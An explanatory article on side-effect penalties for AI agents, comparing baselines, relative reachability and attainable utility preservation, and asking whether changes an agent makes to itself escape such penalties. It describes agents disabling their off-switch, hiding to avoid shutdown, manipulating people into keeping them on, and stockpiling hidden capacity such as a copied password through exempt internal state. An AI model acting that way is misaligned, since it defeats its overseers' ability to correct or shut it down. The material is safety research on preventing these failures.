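# Impact measures for AI agents: do changes an agent makes to itself count as side effects?

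## How a side-effect penalty works

An impact measure, or side-effect penalty, is a number that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward according to how much the agent's actions change things compared with some baseline. It is meant to prevent damage that nobody thought to forbid. In the usual example, a robot is rewarded for carrying a box across a room, and a vase of water stands on the shortest path. Going round the vase takes longer, and the reward depends only on the box, so the robot will probably knock the vase over. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argued from this example that a reward covering one aspect of a large environment amounts to indifference about all the others, and that an agent maximising it may cause major disruption for a tiny gain.

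The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change the agent causes that its task did not call for. A designer who thought of the vase beforehand could penalise the robot for breaking it. But the room also has walls and electrical sockets, and nobody can list every object that a robot might damage. This led to the idea of penalising change itself. Amodei and colleagues expected side effects to do harm on average, because the existing state of a room (or a city) often reflects what people want, and a disturbance tends to move things away from that state. The same concern now arises for software. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), a study of language-model agents that call tools, treats side-effect avoidance as an earlier form of the problem it studies.

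### Reward and value

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) describe an agent interacting with its environment in steps. At each step, the agent receives a state, which is a description of its situation, and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. The agent picks actions using a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state.

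The agent's objective is the return, the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A discount γ between 0 and 1 sets how much less:

return = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Two further quantities are central to the theory of impact measures. V\*(s) is the largest expected return that any policy can obtain starting from state s. Q\*(s,a) is the largest expected return the agent can obtain by taking action a in state s and then acting optimally. Both describe what an agent could achieve from a given state, regardless of what it actually does next.

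Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 on reaching the far side, γ is 0.9, the straight path takes three moves and the detour takes five. Going straight is best, so V\* at the start is 0.9² = 0.81. If the robot first steps to the side, the best remaining route brings the total to five moves, so Q\* for that step is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. The straight path is therefore worth about 0.15 more, and the vase standing on it does not affect either value.

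### The penalty and its weight

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a formula that covers most of the proposals:

total reward = R(s) − λ · d(s, s′)

Here R is the reward for the task, s is the actual state, and s′ is the baseline, meaning how things would or should have been without the agent's interference. The deviation d measures how far apart the two states are, and the weight λ sets how heavily deviation counts against task reward. Designers disagree most about d. Relative reachability penalises the loss of access to states that the agent could have reached from the baseline, while attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalises changes in the agent's ability to achieve other goals. For now, d can be 1 when a vase is broken in one of the two states and whole in the other, and 0 otherwise.

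With λ at zero, there is no penalty and the robot breaks the vase. If the penalty applies once, on the second move, when the robot hits the vase, the straight path is worth 0.81 − 0.9λ, and the detour becomes the better choice once λ exceeds about 0.17. A much higher λ can deter the robot from tasks that require irreversible change. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2019) contrasts breaking the vase, which the robot can avoid while crossing the room, with breaking eggs, which it must do to cook an omelette. λ therefore has to be high enough that the robot takes the detour and low enough that it still cooks the omelette.

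If the penalty's weight, λ, is set too high, the agent doesn't finish its task. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, tested agents in gridworlds, small worlds made of squares, where reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode. Ending the episode also left the agent unable to achieve anything further, and the scaled penalty for that loss was exactly λ. The net reward for finishing was therefore 1 − λ, and no agent finished when λ was above 1. In one of the same gridworlds, low values of λ failed to prevent the side effect, and the agent pushed a crate into a corner from which nothing could move it.

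A designer can tune λ by starting high and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of good values may be narrow, so a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps may skip it and go from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe.

### Three baselines on one conveyor belt

The choice of baseline matters as much as the weight, as a conveyor belt example shows. The belt moves one square after each of the robot's actions, and anything that reaches the end falls off unless someone takes it.

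The simplest baseline is the initial state: compare the world now with the world as it was when the robot started. Put a dish of sushi on the belt and a hungry person at the end of it. The person eats the sushi, the world can no longer return to how it began, and the penalty falls on a robot that had nothing to do with it. The robot can avoid the charge by taking the dish away. Krakovna and colleagues built this restaurant as a gridworld and scored agents from 0, for removing the dish, to 1, for reaching their goal and leaving the diner alone. An agent with no penalty at all scored 0.8. Agents with the initial-state baseline scored 0 when the deviation was relative reachability or attainable utility, so here the safety measure made matters worse. (A cruder deviation, which asked only whether the agent could get back to the starting state, escaped the problem by accident. The answer was no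 whatever the agent did, so the penalty sat at its maximum throughout and influenced nothing.)

The inaction baseline compares the world with how it would be had the agent done nothing from the start. The person eats the sushi in both, so the penalty disappears. But the baseline causes a different problem if the belt carries a vase that will smash when it falls off the end, and the robot gets a reward of 50 for taking it off the belt. Had the robot done nothing, the vase would soon have smashed, so every step after that on which the rescued vase is still whole counts as a deviation. These penalties add up over an episode of twenty steps. The robot can stop them by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it smash after it has received the reward. This is called offsetting, in which the agent undoes the good result of its own task so that the world matches one in which it never acted.

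Krakovna and colleagues found offsetting in five of the eight penalty variants they ran with the inaction baseline, and mixed results in a sixth. The two that reliably avoided it penalized only changes the agent could not reverse. Lifting a vase off a belt is reversible, so it incurred no penalty for the agent to offset.

Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline as a remedy. It compares the actual world with the world that would exist if the agent had done nothing at the latest step only, so doing nothing is never penalized. The robot is now penalized once for the rescue, when it earns the reward. On the next step the vase is intact in both worlds, so the robot gains nothing by putting it back.

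A penalty that compares acting with doing nothing at only the latest step can miss delayed effects. Suppose a vase stands safely on a table and the robot moves it onto the conveyor belt to clear some space. One step later the vase is still whole, as it would have been had the robot left it alone. When it smashes a few steps after that, the comparison starts from a state in which the vase is already on the belt. The vase would smash whether or not the robot acted at that step, so the robot is never penalized for the breakage.

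Inaction rollouts fix this. After each action, the agent uses a model of the world to simulate two futures, one from the state its action produced and one from the state that doing nothing would have produced. In both, it takes the null action (∅) at every later step. The vase smashes in the first future and stays on the table in the second, so the agent is penalized for the action that put the vase on the belt. Turner and colleagues compared the two futures at a single later time, which misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues instead added up the comparisons over all future steps, giving the one k steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ, so that the weights sum to 1. If γ is 0.9, a vase that breaks two steps from now and stays broken adds γ², or 0.81, times as much to the penalty as one that breaks immediately.

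Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, and it passed all of them with the stepwise baseline and rollouts. With the initial-state baseline, it blocked a pallet that had nothing to do with its task. With the inaction baseline, it put the vase back on the belt. A version that learned without a model, and so had no rollouts, disabled its own off-switch, because the shutdown it was avoiding lay more than one step ahead. The gridworlds are tiny, each was designed to bring out one fault, and the agents with rollouts had perfect models of them. The tests show that the faults are real and that the baseline causes several of them, but they are weaker evidence that the repaired version would behave well in larger environments.

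The stepwise baseline has a problem even in theory, because it removes all offsetting, including the kind people want. Lindner and colleagues discuss a robot that opens the front door to go shopping, which will let the wind blow over a vase in the hall unless the robot closes the door behind it. With a rollout, the robot is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce the penalty. In their review *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) suggest a compromise in which the agent compares whole plans over a short window. This would give it a reason to close doors but little reason to reverse things done long ago.

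A rollout also assumes that the agent does nothing after its current action, so if a robot jumps, the penalty ignores its ability to land. Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that stopping dead is hardly passive for a robot carrying a heavy box. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes if the agent driving it does nothing. Because the penalty compares outcomes with that crash, the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee over the seats.

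### What the formula leaves open

"Doing nothing" can mean that nobody ever switched the agent on, or that the agent is present but idle. Krakovna and colleagues treat the null action as equivalent to the agent being off for that step. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, distinguish the two cases by using a separate rule for how the world runs when no agent is deployed. The difference matters because, as Lindner and colleagues note, the mere presence of an agent can affect its surroundings. Defining a world without the agent also requires knowing which part of the world is the agent.

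In the standard model, the agent is whatever learns and decides, and the environment is everything outside it. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. By that rule, a robot's motors and sensors are outside the agent, and so is the computation of its reward. The agent is then roughly just the policy and the process that updates it.

The deviation d, however, compares two states of the environment, so a change inside the agent can affect d only if it changes those states. Suppose the robot spends an evening revising its navigation software and gains new abilities. The box and the vase haven't moved, and a count of broken vases is still zero. The internal exemption is the rule, stated or implied by the formula, that changes inside the agent do not count as impact. A designer can adopt this rule unintentionally, because it follows from what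 they included in the state.

The designer could have defined the state differently. Sutton and Barto allow states that include memories, and actions that are purely mental, such as choosing what to think about. In one of their examples, a robot collects empty soda cans, and its state has only two values, battery high and battery low. A penalty on changes to that state would apply when the robot ran down its own battery but not when it broke a vase.

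Measures that use V\* or Q\* have the same ambiguity. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, showed that both quantities depend on where the boundary is drawn. Suppose two equally likely situations give rewards of 1 and 0, and a preprocessing step makes them indistinguishable. If that step counts as part of the agent, the environment has two states with values 1 and 0, but if it counts as part of the environment, there is one state with value 0.5. Jiang found that for many learning algorithms the choice changes only the description, not the behaviour. A penalty computed from these values is more sensitive to the choice because it goes into the reward the agent maximises, and a different boundary could mean a different penalty for the same act.

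How much this matters depends on what an agent can do to itself. It can learn, and it can gain or lose an ability, as the robot does if it fits itself with a stronger arm or wrecks the arm it has. The textbook rule makes the arm part of the environment, though most people would say that the robot had changed itself. An agent can also give up options, such as by locking the arm so that some actions are no longer available. It can build a successor, a second machine that acts on its own, or rewrite its goal or the code that computes the penalty. For each change, we need to know whether a given penalty counts it and, if not, whether the agent can use the omission to have the effects on the world that the penalty was meant to prevent.

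## Penalties that compare states of the world, and what they leave out

The most direct way to measure deviation is to list features of the world and compare their values with the baseline. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) developed an early measure of this type in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, deliberately excluding the AI's internals.

### Twenty billion questions

Their AI has an ordinary goal, such as filtering spam, and loses utility in proportion to R, which here stands for a penalty, not a reward. The baseline is a world where the AI never switches on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. An AI has low impact if the world given X is much like the world given ¬X.

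The two worlds can't match atom by atom, because whatever the AI does, some particles end up in different places, and the differences grow with time. Most of these differences are unimportant, for example if the US president's atoms are slightly to the left of where they would have been. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe the world with coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They call this approach "twenty billion questions". Two worlds count as the same if they agree on every variable. The list of variables has to be very long and very varied, so that an AI can't gain much power without changing something on it.

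The penalty is then:

R = max |P(V|X) − P(V|¬X)|

V is one complete set of values for the variables, and the maximum is over all such sets. The AI estimates both probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure them. Using probabilities also keeps the penalty small for accidents that no one could foresee. Suppose the AI gives a capricious voter apricots for breakfast instead of biscuits, and that voter's choice then swings a close election. The AI couldn't have predicted this, so each election result was about as likely given X as given ¬X, and the breakfast adds almost nothing to R.

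For example, suppose the formula's only variable is whether the Shanghai exchange closes up or down, and that it closes up with probability 0.7 when the AI is off. If the AI leaves the market alone, the probability is still 0.7 and R is 0. If the AI's trading lowers the probability to 0.3, R is 0.4.

### The electricity exemption

If we add a second variable, whether the AI is drawing power, the penalty no longer distinguishes between the harmless AI and the one that disrupts the market. Both always draw power given X and never do given ¬X. For the harmless AI, the combination "market up, power on" has probability 0.7 given X and 0 given ¬X, so R rises from 0 to 0.7. For the disruptive AI, "market down, power on" has probability 0.7 given X and 0 given ¬X, so R is also 0.7.

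Armstrong and Levinstein rule out variables like this one. They exclude the AI's own electricity consumption because it is too directly connected with whether the AI is on, but they allow the consumption of a whole county if the AI's share is likely to be too small to distinguish from normal variation. This is an explicit exemption for variables internal to the AI.

The other measures need similar exclusions. One checks whether knowing X changes the expected value of many different utility functions, and excludes any function that depends directly on X. Another compares the two probability distributions over worlds as wholes. The standard tool for that, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is infinite here because the event X has probability 1 in one distribution and 0 in the other.

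Even with the AI's electricity off the list, its presence can still affect the remaining variables. People who learn that an AI is running may discuss it, report on it and change economic policy because of it. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore put the AI in a sealed box to keep people from noticing that it is active, whereas designers usually propose boxes to keep an AI from acting on the world. With the AI's activity hidden, any visible difference between X and ¬X should come from its decisions and not from its existence.

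The baseline makes this exemption necessary. The comparison world contains no running AI, so variables that describe the AI will differ whatever it does. If the baseline instead included an idle agent, as in most later work, designers could compare the two agents' memories and batteries just as they compare vases.

### The argument from thinking

A more general argument for exempting internals applies even when the baseline is an idle agent. It has five steps:

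1. An agent can't choose an action without changing internally. As Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out, transistors move electrons when they switch, so every internal decision has some physical effect.
2. A penalty on all internal change therefore applies to everything the agent does.
3. If the penalty records only whether something has changed, every action costs the same. The agent then picks the action it would have picked with no penalty at all. If doing nothing is free and λ is high, it never acts.
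4. If the penalty grows with the amount of internal change, the cheapest plan is the one that takes the least thought. The robot saves on thinking, including the thinking it needs to notice the vase.
5. Neither penalty protects the vase, so designers should leave internal changes out.

Arbital adds that the failure in step 3 could appear late. During training, an AI may have a crude model of the world in which its actions leave most things untouched, so the penalty works. If it later learns that every action affects everything at least slightly, all its options will carry the maximum penalty. By then, the AI could already be too intelligent for anyone to shut down.

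The first step is true, but the same argument would also exempt changes to the outside world. In Arbital's example, a twitch of the thumb has a tiny gravitational effect on atoms at the other side of the galaxy, yet nobody concludes from this that vases shouldn't count. Armstrong and Levinstein responded by choosing coarse variables, and a designer could do the same inside the agent, ignoring individual transistors and recording whether the agent has gained a password. The argument from thinking therefore rules out counting every internal change alike, but still allows a measure to count some of them.

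A penalty that compares states of the world needs a measure of how much they differ, and choosing one is difficult. One option that Arbital discusses is to add up how far every atom has moved compared with a policy of doing nothing. This gives a thought a small penalty and a smashed vase a large one, which seems right, but the physical size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Naiff and Goel repeat an argument of Armstrong's about an AI whose actions slightly unbalance the Earth and so shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing every human would be a trivial change compared with moving that much mass. The same problem arises inside the agent, where copying a bank password moves about as many electrons as copying a line from a weather report.

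Somebody therefore has to decide which changes matter. Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, said on the podcast AXRP that the description of a state should be as coarse as possible while still capturing differences that affect what people want. By that rule, the description would include a stolen password but not the state of a single transistor.

Arbital also leaves open whether a low-impact agent would want its own computations to be low impact. It finds no obvious problem if low impact is part of the agent's utility function, which ranks outcomes. The question matters much more if low impact comes from how the agent searches for plans, because an agent that changed how it thinks might then lose the safeguard.

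### Relative reachability

Relative reachability measures how easily the agent can still reach each state in the model of the environment, so it doesn't need a list of hand-picked variables.

For a single target state y, reach(x; y) is the value V\* of state x for an agent that gets a reward of 1 for arriving at y and nothing otherwise. If the environment is deterministic and the shortest route from x to y takes N steps, reach(x; y) is γᴺ. With γ at 0.9, the current state scores 1, a state two steps away scores 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach scores 0. With γ at 1, every state the agent can reach scores 1, however far away it is, and every other state scores 0.

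The simplest penalty would be 1 − reach(s; s′), which measures how hard it is to get from the actual state s to the baseline s′. Krakovna and colleagues call this unreachability and reject it because the first irreversible action takes it to its maximum. After breaking one vase, a robot could break ninety-nine more at no extra cost. They average over all states instead:

d(s; s′) = average over all states y of max(reach(s′; y) − reach(s; y), 0)

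States that have become harder to reach add to the penalty, and states that have become easier to reach don't reduce it. With two vases, for example, there are four possible states, and all four are reachable while both vases are whole. Breaking one vase puts two of them out of reach for good, so with γ at 1 the penalty is 2/4. Breaking both puts three out of reach, and the penalty is 3/4. (A later penalty based on the agent's ability to do future tasks, from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), is equivalent when nothing is left to chance.)

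The formula doesn't mention the agent's body, but the body is usually part of the state. In an example from *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011), six features describe a robot's situation. Three concern its surroundings: whether the lab is tidy, whether there is mail, and whether someone has asked for coffee. The other three are the robot's location, whether it has the mail, and whether it has the coffee. A model needs features like these to predict the next state from the current state and the action. For example, the result of "move forward" depends on where the robot is and whether its wheels work.

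So a robot can incur a penalty just by walking. Suppose it stands in the middle of an empty corridor of three squares, with γ at 0.9. If it steps to the right-hand square, the reachability of the left-hand square drops from 0.9 to 0.81 and that of the middle square from 1 to 0.9. The right-hand square becomes easier to reach, but the penalty ignores increases. The penalty is therefore (0.09 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about 0.06. With γ at 1 it would be zero, because the robot can walk back.

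In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, the simpler unreachability penalty failed because of the agent's own position. A box blocked the way to the goal. The agent could push it down into a corner, where it would stay forever, or to the right, where the agent could push it back. But pushing it back left the agent on the other side of the box, so the agent couldn't return to the exact starting state in either case. The unreachability penalty was at its maximum of 1 both ways, and the agent took the shorter route, pushing the box into the corner. With the relative reachability penalty, it pushed the box to the right, because a box in the corner puts many more states out of reach.

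Relative reachability also counts damage to the agent's own body. A robot that breaks its arm loses access to every state it needs the arm to bring about, much as it would if someone locked away the objects it handles. Naiff and Goel call this penalty indexical, meaning that it is defined by what this particular agent could do. Twenty billion questions is not indexical, because the air pressure in Dhaka is the same whichever agent the designers assess.

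Knowledge is a harder case. V\* allows for policies the agent hasn't discovered, so learning the way to a room doesn't change how reachable the room is. In the experiments, however, the agents had to estimate reachability from experience. They began by assuming that no state was reachable from any other, and revised this assumption after each move. What an agent had learned therefore affected its penalty, but only because the calculation was approximate.

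### How SafeLife treats the agent

A benchmark's designers also have to decide whether changes to the agent count as side effects. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a benchmark based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for building patterns on blue squares or removing red cells, and then leaves through an exit. Fragile green patterns are often in the way, and the agent loses no points for destroying them.

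To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley let the board run for 1,000 steps after the agent has finished. They run a second copy, in which the agent never acted, up to the same time. For each type of cell, they work out how often it occupies each square in each run and calculate the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to turn one arrangement into the other. A cell that has moved a short way adds a little, and one that has disappeared adds 1. Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, give an example with seven green cells. The agent destroys a stable structure by placing a cell next to it, which gives a distance of 4 and a score of 4/7.

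Researchers can calculate this score for any type of cell, but the benchmark's safety score uses only green cells. The agent isn't a green cell, so where it ends up doesn't affect the safety score.

Wainwright and Eckersley also trained some agents with a simple penalty of λ for every cell that differed from its starting state. They explicitly exempted cells containing the agent or its goals. Without that exemption, stepping off the starting square would change two cells and incur a penalty of 2λ until the agent returned. The exemption seems slightly at odds with the benchmark's rules. Partnership on AI, the organisation behind the project, insists in its guide to the benchmark, *SafeLife*, that a training penalty must apply to all cell types.

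In SafeLife, the exemption left out very little besides the agent's location. Wainwright and Eckersley's agents kept no memory from one step to the next, so they easily got caught in loops when they met an obstacle, and they couldn't collect information during a level and use it later. SafeLife scores, including those that *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reported for AUP, are therefore weak evidence about agents that can store information.

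### One room, five variables

An example shows the effect of the boundary. A robot has to carry a box across a room, and five variables describe the situation: the vase (whole or broken), the door (closed or open), the robot's position (near side or far side), its battery (full or low) and its memory (blank or written). The baseline is an idle robot on the near side with a full battery and a blank memory, in a room with a whole vase and a closed door.

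The simplest score is the number of variables that have changed. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) uses such a count for agents that learn reusable skills, defining a skill's side effects as the expected number of variables that differ between start and finish, excluding those the skill is supposed to change. The counts in the table include intended changes. Only the detour drains the battery. The robot stores its route in memory on every crossing, and in the last row it also stores a password copied from a note on the wall.

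| Plan | Vase | Door | Position | Battery | Memory | Score, vase and door only | Score, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | same | same | same | same | same | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | same | same | changed | changed | changed | 0 | 3 |
| Straight path | changed | same | changed | same | changed | 1 | 3 |
| Detour, copying the password | same | same | changed | changed | changed | 0 | 3 |

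When the penalty counts only the vase and door, it works as intended, and only the straight path is penalized. When it counts all five variables, draining the battery adds as much to the penalty as breaking the vase. The detour and the straight path then both have a penalty of 3, so the robot takes the quicker route and breaks the vase.

Naiff and Goel write a version of twenty billion questions that uses the largest change in any single variable instead of the total. When all five variables are counted, every plan except staying idle scores 1, so the robot either stays where it is or crosses as if there were no penalty, as the argument from thinking implies.

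Relative reachability handles the same five variables better. Suppose γ is 1, there is a charger on each side of the room, and the robot can erase its memory. The robot can then undo every change the detour makes, so the detour's penalty is 0. The straight path makes 16 of the 32 possible states unreachable, so its penalty is 1/2. If the description included only the vase and the door, the straight path would make 2 of 4 states unreachable, and its penalty would still be 1/2. Including the robot's internal variables makes no difference here, because the robot can reverse every change to them. Without chargers, though, the detour makes every state with a full battery unreachable, the straight path makes every state with a whole vase unreachable, and the two penalties are equal again.

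None of these scores identifies the copied password as a side effect. The count over all five variables gives it a score of 3, the same as a harmless detour, because "memory written" covers both. Relative reachability gives it 0 because the robot could always delete the password. Redrawing the agent boundary so that the penalty covers memory is therefore not enough. The state description must also distinguish a stored password from a stored route, and the penalty must apply to changes that the agent could reverse but might not.

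### What the exemption hides

If the description covers only the vase and the door, it leaves out the password. It also leaves out any other capacity that the robot builds up inside itself, such as a faster planning program or a set of charged spare batteries. Naiff and Goel note that an agent that gains power becomes more capable of high impact even under twenty billion questions.

An agent can't always exploit this. "Twenty billion questions" compares the AI's expected effects on the future. If bank balances are on its list, a plan to copy a password and later empty a bank account incurs a penalty for the empty account from the start, even if the AI hides the password in memory. But the AI may store the password with no plan to use it, and its designers may later give it a new task or lower the penalty's weight. They would then be relying on a low score that didn't count the stored password.

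A more serious problem arises if the stored capacity becomes very large. Armstrong and Levinstein accept that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set the variables to any values it liked, including those they would have had without it. The long list of variables is meant to catch the AI earlier, while it is still gaining power and can't avoid disturbing them. If the AI can gain much of that power inside the exempt region, the list may not catch it in time.

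They acknowledge a similar risk in another exemption. To get useful advice from a low-impact AI, they suggest leaving the content of its message out of the penalty. This blocks other routes to influence, but they warn that the message itself can still be very dangerous.

A penalty that ignores everything inside a robot can still register the fuel and parts the robot uses, because the robot has to take them from somewhere. If it takes a battery from a shelf, the shelf has one battery fewer. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) reports a test in which an agent could keep a train running by fetching a battery for it. A penalty on deviation and a penalty on lost reachability both counted picking up the battery as a side effect, even though the train's owner wanted it used. In the harder of two versions, an agent with no penalty let the train run out of power, and neither penalty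 solved the problem.

Coarse variables make this check less reliable. A county's electricity figures would reveal an AI that used as much power as a steelworks, but not one that charged a large store of batteries slowly over several years. Armstrong and Levinstein allow the county's consumption onto the list on the condition that the AI's share would be lost in the noise. Copying information doesn't leave even a small gap, because the note with the password is still on the wall after the robot has read it.

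## Penalties on what the agent is able to achieve

A penalty on changed variables or lost states works only as well as the description of the world it relies on. In 2018 Alexander Turner, who worked on side effects as a graduate student at Oregon State University, proposed attainable utility preservation (AUP), which instead penalizes an agent for changing how well it could do at goals it isn't pursuing.

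### From effects to abilities

Turner proposed that an event's impact on someone is the change in their ability to get what they want, however many atoms or objects the event involves. A robot that bends one paperclip uses a little wire and energy, and almost everything else it could have done is still possible. If it turns the planet into paperclips, no resources remain for any other goal.

AUP measures what the agent is able to achieve, but people care about what they themselves can achieve. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, raised this with Turner in 2021, saying that when a robot breaks your vase, the loss seems to be yours rather than the robot's. Turner answered that a person's possible actions are hard to quantify, and that the robot's abilities at least set a lower bound on the person's. If people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing, there is a limit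 to how far the value they can get from it can fall. Turner admitted that the robot's abilities correspond only loosely to the person's, since a robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than its owner.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues argue for AUP by pointing out that designers give an agent a reward, watch what it does, and then correct the reward. Designers can easily redirect a factory robot that goes to the wrong place, but correcting its reward comes too late if it has already wrecked expensive machinery on the way. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue the correct reward, which nobody has written down yet. Turner and colleagues assume that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals rise and fall together, so an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one.

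### The formula

The designer supplies some auxiliary rewards, R₁ to R_N. For each one, Q\*ᵢ(s,a) is the most the agent could earn if it took action a now and pursued Rᵢ from then on. The penalty compares this with doing nothing at the current step:

penalty(s,a) = Σ |Q\*ᵢ(s,a) − Q\*ᵢ(s,∅)|

The size of an auxiliary reward is arbitrary, so the penalty needs a scale. If all the auxiliary rewards are positive, the designer can divide by the total that the agent could earn after doing nothing:

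total reward = R(s,a) − λ · penalty(s,a) / Σ Q\*ᵢ(s,∅)

Multiplying every auxiliary reward by 100 now leaves the scaled penalty unchanged. An action that leaves the agent unable to earn any auxiliary reward has a scaled penalty of 1.

Suppose the robot in the room with the vase has three auxiliary rewards, and after doing nothing it could earn 5, 3 and 2 from them. Walking through the vase reduces the first to 0, because that reward depended on the vase. It raises the second to 3.5, because the robot is now closer to where it earns that reward, and leaves the third at 2. The sizes of these changes add up to a penalty of 5 + 0.5 + 0 = 5.5, which is divided by a scale of 10 to give 0.55. With λ at 0.67, the robot loses about 0.37 of reward.

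Because the formula takes an absolute value, the gain of 0.5 adds to the penalty. A gain in ability may do no obvious harm, but it can make an agent harder to correct. Correction requires that the agent remain able to do the right task and that people remain able to give it that task. Suppose a robot expects its designers to shut it down, so it hides somewhere in the factory. It is then more able to achieve every auxiliary goal than if it were off. A penalty on losses alone would be zero, even though the designers had lost control of the robot.

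Relative reachability is a special case of this scheme that uses one auxiliary reward for each state and penalizes only losses. It requires the reachability of every state from every other, whereas AUP requires one set of Q\* values for each auxiliary reward the designer chooses.

### Why an agent can't change one ability alone

If an agent could get better at its own goal without changing any of its other abilities, the penalty would miss the change. A theorem for Turner's first version of AUP, from 2018, rules this out. It shows that if an action changes how well the agent could do at its own goal, compared with doing nothing, it also changes how well the agent could do at some other goal. The auxiliary goals in this version are all the utility functions a computer could calculate, with less weight on those that need longer programs. Each utility function gives a score between 0 and 1 to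 a history, which is a sequence of the agent's actions and observations.

In the proof, a history contains only actions and observations, so any improvement must come from one or the other. Turner assumes that the agent always has full control over its actions, which means it could already have chosen high-scoring ones. The improvement must therefore come from the agent being more likely to observe something that its goal scores highly. Any other goal that scores the same observation highly has become easier too, and at least one such goal exists. The same argument applies to a loss.

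The theorem as stated is easy to satisfy. Halving every score in the agent's own utility function produces a different function, and the agent's ability to achieve it changes whenever its ability to achieve the original does. The theorem also gives no lower bound on the change, and it doesn't guarantee that a designer who picks 30 auxiliary rewards will include one that the agent becomes more or less able to achieve. The proof is more informative than the conclusion because it shows that goals share observations, so the agent's ability to achieve one tends to change along with its ability to achieve others. Experiments are needed to measure how strong this tendency is.

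Because of the assumption about actions, the formalism covers only some of the changes an agent can make to itself. It covers a robot that locks its own arm, since the robot can still send the command to lift and only the observation that follows is different. It doesn't cover an agent that has altered which commands it will send.

### The paint and the closet

Turner worked through a small example. An agent stands beside a bucket of paint, with a closet behind it that has a one-way door. It can do nothing, enter the closet for good, or knock over the bucket, which paints the next square. Its own goal is to have that square painted. There are four equally weighted auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if the agent can still achieve it and 0 if it can't.

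| Goal | After doing nothing | After spilling the paint | After entering the closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square painted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Square unpainted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent in the closet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Agent outside the closet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

In the 2018 version, the scale is the penalty for a small reference action, such as making one paperclip, multiplied by a budget N. Here the reference penalty is 0.5 and N is 1, so dividing by the scale doubles every penalty. Spilling the paint earns 1 for the agent's own goal and loses 1/2, for a total of 1/2. Entering the closet earns nothing and loses 1. The agent spills the paint and then stays where it is.

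Entering the closet changes only the agent's position, but its penalty is twice as large as the penalty for painting the square, which permanently changes the room. A penalty based on a list of variables that included the square's colour but not the agent's position would rank the two actions the other way round.

A change to the agent counts even when no auxiliary goal mentions the agent, as long as it affects what the agent can bring about. Two of the four goals here are about the agent's position, but without them entering the closet still has a penalty of 1/2, the same as spilling the paint. Spilling the paint makes it impossible for the square to be unpainted. An agent in the closet can no longer reach the bucket, so it can't paint the square.

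### The off-switch

AUP treats the agent's own shutdown as about the largest change there is, because in Turner's formalism an agent that is off observes nothing more, so every utility function gives it 0 from then on. Armstrong and Levinstein, by contrast, left the AI's own electricity consumption off their list.

Turner's second example has three squares in a row, with the agent on the left one, where it wants to be. The auxiliary goals are to be on the left, middle and right squares. A person nearby is 95% likely to switch the agent off, unless the agent disables the switch first. If it does nothing, then in 95% of cases it ends up able to achieve none of the three goals. If it disables the switch, it can achieve all of them. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore

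0.95 × (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 19/20

The agent can also shut itself down. In 95% of cases it would have been off anyway, so shutting down changes the outcome only in the other 5%, and the penalty is 1/20. With the same scale as before, the penalty is 1.9 for disabling the switch and 0.1 for shutting down. The agent can gain at most 1 from its own goal, so it won't disable the switch.

These penalties depend on what the agent expects. If the person were only 5% likely to press the switch, the figures would swap, and the agent would be penalized 19/20 for shutting itself down. AUP pushes the agent to keep its chance of survival as it is, whether high or low. Turner also considered an agent that expects no interference and then sees the person bring out the switch. AUP now compares the agent's actions against a baseline in which shutdown is almost certain, so disabling the switch incurs a large penalty.

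The protection weakens as the budget N grows. Turner proved that the agent leaves the switch alone whenever the utility it would gain by staying on is less than the scaled penalty. With N at 3 instead of 1, the scaled penalty for disabling the switch falls to about 0.63. The agent would then get 1 − 0.63 = 0.37 by disabling the switch and 0.05 by doing nothing, so it would disable the switch. Even an agent that leaves the switch alone may still resist shutdown in other ways. On AXRP, Turner said that AUP helps with physically turning an agent off, but does little to stop it manipulating people into leaving it on, except where manipulation is a way of gaining power.

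### A shutdown five minutes away

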